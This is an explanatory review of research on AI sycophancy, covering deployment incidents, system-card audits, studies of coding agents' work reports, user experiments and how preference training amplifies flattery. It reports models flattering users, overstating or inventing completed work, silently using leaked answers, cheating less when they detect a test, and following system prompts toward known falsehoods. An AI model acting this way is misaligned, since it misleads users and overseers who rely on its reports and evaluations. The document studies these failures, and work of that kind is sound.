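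The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI released the model despite a few testers' unease because its quantitative results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

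OpenAI then promised several changes:

- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems of behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.
- It would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

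Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click, but neither reliably shows whether the work was correct. An analyst may stay satisfied for years if she never discovers the mistake in her forecast.

The episode is strong evidence that a major product can become much more sycophantic by accident, and that ordinary measures of success can help such a change get released. It provides little evidence of how common sycophancy is, since neither account reports what share of answers were sycophantic before, during or after the update. The quick discovery is also less reassuring than it seems, because OpenAI was comparing the model with a version that people had used a few days earlier. If ChatGPT had always flattered people moderately, the weekend's feedback would not have looked unusual.

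### Guidance conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy rates from live conversations. Researchers randomly sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. An AI classifier selected 37,657 of these, about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. It excluded requests for facts or general opinions.

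An automatic classifier then checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. One of Anthropic's examples of a bad answer is agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call."

The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they contributed about 3 of the 9 percentage points, and the rate for everything else averaged about 7%. Career and professional questions made up 26% of the sample. Their rate was probably much closer to 7% than 25%, because Anthropic names only relationships and spirituality as exceptions to the generally low rates.

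Even so, career guidance is only part of what people use an assistant for at work. If an analyst pastes in a spreadsheet and asks whether it looks solid, her conversation would fall outside the sample because she isn't asking for guidance about her own life.

The 9% figure also depends on the classifier's accuracy. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade conversations automatically, and staff checked a small subset of the results by hand. When a behaviour is uncommon, small grading errors can greatly distort its reported rate. For example, if the true rate were 5%, a grader that caught 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones would report about 9%. Errors could just as easily make the reported rate too low. If the analyst's spreadsheet didn't mark the hotel's order as a single purchase, the assistant would praise a bad forecast and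 the grader would not flag it.

Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back, at 18% versus 9% when they did not. (Given how often people push back, these rates imply an overall rate of about 10%, not 9%, so Anthropic may have calculated them on slightly different sets of conversations.) The difference fits the benchmark finding that models give way under pressure. But part of it may come from the scoring, because one of the classifier's criteria is whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that criterion only when someone pushes back.

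Anthropic suggests that pushback helps explain the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships, because people pushed back in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. But if pushback adds 9 points to the rate of sycophancy, those 6 extra points of pushback explain only about half a point of a difference of around 18 points. Anthropic also mentions that Claude hears only one side of the story, which seems more important. Claude often agreed that an absent person was in the wrong based only on the user's account. Complaints about a manager or a client are also one-sided, so an office worker might meet the same problem in a conversation that looks like career advice.

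Anthropic used these findings to change how it trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers identified how people had pushed back before Claude gave a sycophantic answer, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to build synthetic training scenarios about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

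To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new models part of each conversation as though they had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so this setup makes it harder for them to change course. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved across the other subjects.

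One user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth after the user objected. Opus 4.7 agreed with the user only in part. It replied that the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Many things change between model generations, and the company had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the synthetic scenarios for comparison. The halved rate on this test also does not mean that sycophancy halved in actual use. Anthropic chose the test conversations because earlier models had failed in them, which may put those models at a disadvantage, and users who share conversations may not be typical. Repeating the original survey on conversations with Opus 4.7 would be a more direct check.

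### Developers' tests of newer models

Developers also report sycophancy in system cards, the technical documents they publish with new models. In OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5, GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145 on prepared messages resembling real traffic, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning version, where lower is better. The card also gave results from early A/B tests on real users, in which the main model's rate of sycophantic responses was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

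The live comparison is more useful because it covers the product people were using, but OpenAI gave only the relative fall. A 75% drop could mean going from 20% of responses to 5%, or from 2% to 0.5%, and those would matter very differently to someone who relies on ChatGPT every day. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in GPT-5's training, so part of what the model learned may have been its graders' criteria.

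Anthropic's recent system cards rely mostly on simulated conversations to measure sycophancy. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes the method most fully. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran most of the relevant tests on Mythos.

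The main test is an automated audit. Anthropic wrote about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly by hand, covering attempted misuse, opportunities for various kinds of bad behaviour, and routine tasks. An AI investigator turned each description into a simulated situation. It could play the user, write the system prompt, invent tool results, and rewind or restart the conversation. Two investigator models ran the scenarios, producing about 4,100 sessions for each model tested. A judge model then scored every session on several dozen qualities, with a maximum score of 10.

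For this audit, Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Extreme cases, in which a model encourages a user's delusions, have a separate score. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than previously released models. It also invented or misrepresented its inputs less and was less likely to claim that it had completed a task when it had not. (On excessively discouraging or moralising replies, however, it did worse than Mythos 5.)

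The audit can show that one Claude model did better than another on the same scenarios, but not how often users will encounter flattery. The judge scores every session for sycophancy, including those about weapons or hacking, where it seldom arises. In a made-up example, only 200 of the 4,100 sessions give a model much opportunity to flatter. A model that averaged 5 in those sessions and 1 in the rest would score about 1.2 overall. A new model that averaged 3 and 1 would score about 1.1, so a considerable improvement would look tiny on the chart. Anthropic says the scores don't mean much by themselves and advises readers to use them mainly for comparing models.

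Anthropic's scores also cannot be compared with OpenAI's 0.052 or with the 9% figure for guidance conversations, because the measurements use different material, different graders and different definitions of sycophancy.

Claude Mythos 5 served as judge and as one of the two investigators, and a variant of it was the other. A judge from the same family might miss habits that it shares with the model under test. Anthropic checked for one kind of favouritism by telling models that a transcript came from Claude or from another company's model and comparing the grades. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, so there is little sign of open favouritism in the Mythos 5 judge. Even the bias in Mythos 5.1 was slight, at 0.1 points out of 10 in Claude's favour. The check would not detect flattery that all Claude models grade as normal politeness.

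The audit has other gaps that matter for office work. Most sessions are in English. Few are very long, and a model may give way only after many turns of persuasion. Anthropic mainly tests the model itself rather than finished products such as the Claude app, whose instructions may change how the model behaves.

The same card also reports a less favourable result on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure from a user or a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The decline came from system prompts that steered the model towards claims it recognised as false but judged to be low-harm, such as that the moon landing was fake. In business software, the company that built the product usually writes the system prompt, not the person using it. A model can therefore flatter its users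 less while becoming more willing to mislead them on someone else's instructions, and that willingness is closer to capture than to sycophancy.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic looks for this with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, which another model then scores. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changes behaviour. If a model flatters less when it suspects a test, the audit will understate how much it flatters in use, but the sycophancy scores may be accurate if awareness only makes the model more careful about security.

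*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which an outside tester gave models a task designed to tempt them into an improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after the tester added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than flattery. Still, it suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior, which is a reason to trust live data more than simulations for the newest models.

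### Coding agents' reports on their own work

A coding agent usually finishes with a short report of what it did. Developers who hand over a long task often read little else, so a report that flatters the agent's work can do more harm than praise for the developer's work. Public evidence on this problem includes real sessions that outside researchers could examine.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied how often agents' reports make false or unsupported claims about their actions or results, which they call unfaithful reports. They randomly selected 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and agents, and took one report from each where possible, which gave them 435 they could assess. One researcher compared each report with the record of what the agent had done up to that point,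 and another verified the judgements.

They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Longer reports have more chances to include an unfaithful claim, so the share of individual claims also matters. The paper's figures for automated detection imply that about a fifth of the claims it could settle were unfaithful, and that at least two-thirds of those came from the reports with three or more. A developer who finds one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest.

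The researchers studied what kinds of claim go wrong using a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged an agent's report and the agent had admitted the fault. An admission alone is weak evidence of an error, since models in benchmarks often abandon correct answers when users object. So the researchers checked the disputed claims against the records and classified the 339 for which there was enough evidence. About 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. The others misreported an observation, misattributed work or evidence, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

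Overstated reports often contained a lot of truth. In two cases, agents did real work and ran real tests, but the tests didn't support their conclusions. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the change never reached where the developer needed it. The other tested a plug-in with a stand-in for part of the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung on the user's next attempt.

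Not every such error is flattering. One agent found six items on a to-do list, added four and reported a total of 14. An overstated success may simply result from a failure to check the work. It also doesn't always fit Li and colleagues' definition of sycophancy, since the user may have given no cue. But the effect on the user can be much the same, because the developer gets the welcome news that the job is finished when the facts do not justify it.

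Handling these mistakes after a challenge took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The time excludes pauses while the agent waited for the user, so it misses some of the user's effort. An automated classifier, whose labels the researchers reviewed, marked 40% of user messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. These figures cover only problems that somebody noticed. They exclude the harm from accepting a false report and building on it, which might be larger.

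A second AI can catch many of the errors if it has access to the full record. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a report, it flagged 60% of those that human annotators had identified. With a purpose-built procedure based on the common types of error, it flagged 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The paper compares these results with human judgements on the same 435 reports, excluding some that the software could not process, so performance on other companies' projects may differ.

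Anthropic publishes a far lower rate for false self-reports. During reinforcement learning, an automated classifier flags episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. In training environments that all the compared models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for other recent Claude models.

The gap between 37% and 0.18% comes mostly from what the two groups counted. Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, so nearly everything it flags is a real case, but it misses others. Yang, He and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, such as saying, after a limited test, that a program would start normally. They also studied sessions with various agents on developers' own projects, while Anthropic studied its own models on training exercises. Anthropic's figures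 are good evidence that blatant false reports became less common from Opus 4.6 to its newer models on the same kinds of task, but not that a developer can trust 99.8% of reports.

Anthropic's card itself includes examples of behavior that such a rate can miss. In one test, the company left the solution to a coding task in the files and checked whether the model disclosed using it. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A model can do this without making a false statement, but a manager assessing the agent's ability would want to know that it had used the answer.

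In another example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. It produced two strategies and reported that in its runs the second "wins decisively". It had no means of running code in that conversation, so the runs never took place. When Anthropic translated the model's internal activity into words, the result described an invented account of an experiment, though such translations may be wrong.

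Polished descriptions can also mislead the people checking the work. In peralice's test, Fable 5.2 at first seemed to have almost stopped cheating. The automatic grader flagged a few attempts, but these looked like grader errors because the model's explanations were convincing. The tester had to compare the explanations with the code to discover that the model had described solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference changed what the code did.

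## Experiments on people who use flattering assistants

Records of deployed assistants show that flattery occurs, but not how it affects users. To study its effects, researchers give people more and less flattering versions of an assistant, randomizing either which version each person uses or the order in which they use them, and compare what people do next. Most of these experiments concern personal disputes or political opinions, and only a few resemble office work.

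### Students repairing faulty code

In the experiment most like a real job, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. The students, all from one university, knew the basics of the field but were not experts. One program predicted which people earn high incomes, and the other predicted which wines are high quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual mistakes in each. For example, the income program didn't account for how few high earners were in its data. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, and worked on one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. Nobody told them that the chatbots differed.

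Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, with system prompts that introduced the model as an AI tutor and an expert in machine learning. Before either chatbot replied, a separate model with access to the solutions inferred the student's beliefs and misconceptions and gave the chatbot a list of them. The highly sycophantic chatbot's prompt told it to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, to offer solutions that fitted those beliefs even when the solutions were wrong, and never to correct or challenge the student or hint at a better answer. The less sycophantic chatbot's prompt had no such rules, and the list of misconceptions was enough to make GPT-4.1 correct them.

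Bo and colleagues tested each student's repaired program on new data using the F1 measure, which falls when a program misses cases or raises false alarms. They converted the results to a scale where 0% is the original program and 100% is the fully repaired one. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot but only 5% with the highly sycophantic one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. If the original program scored 0.40 and the fully repaired one 0.70, these averages would mean final scores of about 0.55 and 0.41. Results varied so widely with the highly sycophantic chatbot that some students must have made their programs worse.

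The students suggested mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on them to a similar extent. But they spent 47% of their time with the highly sycophantic chatbot acting on bad advice, compared with 3% with the other. One student suggested an irrelevant fix, and the chatbot approved it and supplied the code. The student then spent several turns trying to get that code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

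Before and after each session, the students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program. The number of correct beliefs they held did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The less sycophantic chatbot reduced students' confidence in their mistaken beliefs, but the highly sycophantic one did not.

Only seven of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. Another five noticed other differences, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed none. Ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. The students did sense some difference, since they credited the less sycophantic chatbot with more alternative ideas and thought their programs had improved more with it. But many who had noticed a difference in the replies attributed it to their own questions. One student, sure that a model was not overfitting (learning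 its training data too closely to handle new cases), ignored the chatbot's correct warning that it was, and then gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability.

The experiment's design probably exaggerates the effect. A commercial assistant is unlikely to have instructions never to correct users, and the less sycophantic chatbot had help from a model with access to the answers. Bo and colleagues also encouraged students to start from their own theories. In pilot sessions, open requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" had revealed little of what people believed, and the two chatbots had behaved alike. No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether a flattering assistant is worse than none. But it is good evidence that flattery can cancel most of the benefit of a capable assistant, at least for novices who begin with a wrong idea.

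### How often models approve of what people do

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). Some of them had also built the ELEPHANT benchmark. The team first compared 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with human advisers, mostly Reddit users but also a few professional columnists.

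Their best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% is a difference in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports it as a chatbot being 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm someone's view. According to the counts in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, people approved of the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, and the models in 87% on average, a gap of 48 points (the *Science* article gives both 48% and 49%). The models therefore approved 2.2 times as often as people did, or about 120% more.

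These rates leave out every reply that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which was most of them. Human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality, so the researchers restricted the main measure to explicit positions. The preprint's counts also allow a calculation over all replies:

| Share of all replies | Models (average) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly approve of the action | 25% | 12% |
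| Explicitly disapprove of it | 3% | 19% |
| Take no explicit position | 72% | 69% |

On this count, the models gave explicit approval about twice as often as people did and disapproved about one-sixth as often. Someone who asks a model for advice is therefore more likely to miss an objection that a person would have raised than to receive lavish praise.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 Reddit posts of the kind in ELEPHANT, where the forum had blamed the writer for a dispute. The models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. A third set had 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts, some of which could happen in any office, such as pretending to have sent documents earlier or copying a supervisor's signature onto work. When the models took a position, they approved of the act 47% of the time on average. In the preprint, the rates ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's.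 This set has no human comparison, and only about 2% of its statements concerned misconduct at work.

### What approval does to people in a dispute

The second part of the study consisted of three preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers had registered their plans in advance. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes that the Reddit forum had decided against the writer, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. All of them then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair matters, for instance by apologising, on seven-point scales. The table gives the differences between people who received approval and those who received disapproval:

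| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

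The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Cheng and colleagues report that 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply from the assistant, compared with 50% after an approving one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody had to send it.

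Neither a friendly tone nor the label changed the effect on people's judgement. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Knowing that advice comes from a machine therefore seems to offer little protection. The effect may occur because the approving chatbot encouraged people to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

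The comparison has a serious weakness because, in the live conversations, the researchers prompted the "non-sycophantic" chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user described. The experiment therefore compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one whose verdict was equally fixed in advance. It had no neutral version, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the results don't show how much the flattery raised people's confidence and how much the criticism lowered it. Some of the people whom the critical chatbot made more willing to apologise may also have done nothing wrong.

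The flattering version was realistic in that it approved of users' actions about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when the researchers gave them the same conversations without special instructions. The study is strong evidence that the position an assistant takes affects how people see a dispute, but weaker evidence that using an ordinary assistant leaves them worse off than thinking it over alone.

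### Opinions, certainty and self-image

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in political opinions. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot that challenged their beliefs had the opposite effect. People who had talked to the sycophantic version were also more likely to rate themselves above average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits. Participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them over the disagreeable ones.

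Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme by giving them a one-sided selection of facts, while people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them. At work, an assistant may therefore do more damage by leaving out a relevant fact than by giving a compliment. If it praises the furniture company's sales forecast but still mentions that the hotel's order was a one-off, the analyst can correct the forecast.

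In analytical work, how certain people feel affects when they stop checking. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examined this by asking 557 people to discover a hidden rule. The psychologist Peter Wason devised this task to study confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. The experiment compared an unmodified GPT chatbot with versions that gave confirming or disconfirming feedback. In a review of related work, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann cite the paper as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias.

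### An assistant can flatter and still help

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), points the other way. The 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, making decisions on subjects such as investment, stock-market forecasts and contributions to a shared fund. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chatbot.

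The researchers wanted to know whether AI pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. Suppose people who lean towards a high forecast predict 12% growth on average, and people who lean towards a low one predict 4%. The chatbot has polarised the two groups if these averages move to 14% and 2% after they talk to it, and has brought them closer together if the averages move to 10% and 5%.

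The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the user's leaning than one against it. Yet it brought the groups closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. This convergence was statistically significant in ten of the 30 tasks, and in one task the chatbot significantly polarised people. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that AI would polarise people in these tasks.

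In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain that would move an average participant from the 50th to roughly the 55th percentile. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias towards the user's view. In tasks without a correct answer, they found that people became more confident but could not measure whether their decisions improved.

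The more sycophantic chatbot favoured supporting arguments by 59 points and did less to bring the groups together, but it did not leave people more polarised than those who had no chatbot.

These findings are compatible with the others because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with a critical one, Bo and colleagues compared one with a tutor that corrected mistakes, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant with no assistant. An assistant can easily be better than none and worse than a candid one. Rathje and colleagues' results are also compatible because, by Conlon and Schwardmann's account, the standard models in that study had no effect on political attitudes, and only models instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. The comparison with no assistant is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use AI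 at all, and it is fairly encouraging. Someone who already depends on an assistant has more reason to ask how much worse a flattering one is than a candid one.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit

Companies often judge an assistant by asking people whether they liked it, and these experiments show how misleading the answers can be. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the experiments that reported the comparison as a percentage, they also trusted the approving chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In the imagined disputes, people were giving higher marks to replies that had moved them further from the forum's verdict. (Whether preferences of this kind make models sycophantic during training is a separate question.)

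Students in Bo and colleagues' experiment rated two chatbots similarly helpful even though the chatbots' results differed by a factor of ten, so a company that surveyed the students would have judged the chatbots about equal.

People also misjudge which assistant is biased. Rathje and colleagues' participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people were about equally likely to call the chatbot objective, without being asked, whether it was instructed to approve (7%) or disapprove (8%).

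Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared ratings with accuracy more directly. They used system prompts to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version put accuracy before agreement, two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no special instructions. They first ran each version through a benchmark in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales:

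| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Respect, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate version received the lowest ratings. Among the other three, accuracy fell from 60% to 9% with no significant change in ratings, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the drop.

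But this does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the benchmark and the discussions covered different subjects, and the participants never saw the failures. The prompts also changed both the assistant's manner and its willingness to disagree. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a more tactful version might be both accurate and popular.

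People don't seem to rate assistants higher when they flatter more than usual. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly above the default, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, providers who follow satisfaction ratings have little reason to make their assistants either more flattering or more candid.

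Flattery did not measurably harm performance on the one everyday office writing task in these studies. Naveed and Fain asked another 198 people to draft two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, get feedback on each from one version of the assistant, and revise them. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups. An AI grader that was not told which version people had used rated the revised emails 0.24 to 0.34 points higher than the drafts on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ significantly between the groups. The estimates do not rule out a difference of up to about 0.2 points from the default version. The emails may have been too simple to benefit much from criticism, and a budget or contract would be a harder test.

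### How far the findings apply to work

Few experiments have varied how much an assistant flatters managers, programmers, clinicians or forecasters while they do their own jobs, and none of the experiments described here did so. Bo and colleagues tested students. Cheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, as did Naveed and Fain. Many of these people presumably have jobs, but the researchers did not test them on work they knew well. An expert may be better at spotting bad advice, or may give an assistant more confident opinions to agree with.

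Work has safeguards that personal disputes lack, such as software tests, reviews by colleagues, and complaints from clients. The students repairing code had a similar safeguard, because they could see their program's scores, including its F1 score on test data, whenever they ran it. They could tell from a poor score that something was wrong but not what, and the sycophantic chatbot kept endorsing their wrong explanations.

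Review by a colleague reduces the harm but may not remove the difference between candid and flattering assistants. Suppose an analyst leaves a serious error in 5 of every 100 reports when she uses a candid assistant and in 10 when she uses a flattering one, and her reviewer catches 80% of them. Clients then receive one bad report in 100 with the candid assistant and two with the flattering one. If flattery has also made her more confident, she may argue with the reviewer and win more often than she should. If that lowered the reviewer's success rate to 60%, clients would receive four bad reports in 100. No experiment has measured this effect on reviewers, but Cheng and colleagues found that approval makes people more convinced they are right, which is a reason to expect it.

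It also matters how soon people discover a mistake. A programmer whose code fails a test loses a few minutes. If the furniture company's analyst forecasts sales of $2.42 million instead of $2.1 million, the company may buy stock for $320,000 of sales that never happen, and nobody will know until the quarter ends. People may never discover some mistakes, such as turning down a good candidate.

The findings about conflict apply most directly to conflict at work, where the assistant again gets only one side's account and no test will show that its sympathy was misplaced. If its reply makes an employee less willing to apologise to a manager, the harm could last longer than the harm from a spreadsheet error.

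The conversations in all of these experiments were also short, lasting from a few minutes to a quarter of an hour, whereas people may use an assistant at work for years and could learn to discount its praise. Among the students in Bo and colleagues' study, sycophancy did less harm to the beliefs of those who often used chatbots. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did. But neither study assigned people to be frequent users, so these people may have differed from the start.

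## Studies of where sycophancy comes from

People often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers train assistants on ratings. Many researchers have therefore blamed preference training for sycophancy, but few tested the same model before and after each stage of training until several teams did so in 2026. Their results cast doubt on this explanation but don't fully replace it.

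### The standard explanation

The explanation for sycophancy came partly from a test of opinions in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). In the test, a simulated user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models sided with the user more often, which suggested that sycophancy could get worse as models grow.

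Researchers came to associate sycophancy with RLHF, although early results gave them little reason to. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in large base models, which have had only pre-training, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed it. Later studies disagreed on whether base models are sycophantic. In 2023, one team found sycophancy in Google's large PaLM base models and saw instruction tuning increase it. The same year, a writer known as nostalgebraist reran part of the opinion test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

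*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided better evidence that preference training contributes to sycophancy. The study tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. They also gave up correct answers when users questioned them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

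Sharma and colleagues tested whether people's choices reward such behaviour, using 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply was chosen. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

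Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models (another name for reward models) usually favoured a correct reply over a well-written one that confirmed the user's mistake, but not always. They then optimised answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. They concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause, a more cautious claim than the one that later became common.

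### How a small bias can grow

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how an advantage as small as 6 points could produce an assistant that routinely flatters people.

Under the usual formula, if raters choose one reply over another 60% of the time, the reward model scores the first reply higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. After idealised training on these scores, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly the developer optimises for the score.

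Suppose that before preference training an assistant endorses the furniture company's flawed forecast in 30% of its replies and corrects it in the other 70%. Raters slightly prefer endorsement, by 60 to 40, and all replies of each kind have the same score. Every unit of β then multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5:

| Optimisation strength (β) | Share of replies that endorse the forecast |
|---|---|
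| 0 (before preference training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

The raters' opinion is the same in every row. Stronger optimisation turns their mild preference into a near certainty.

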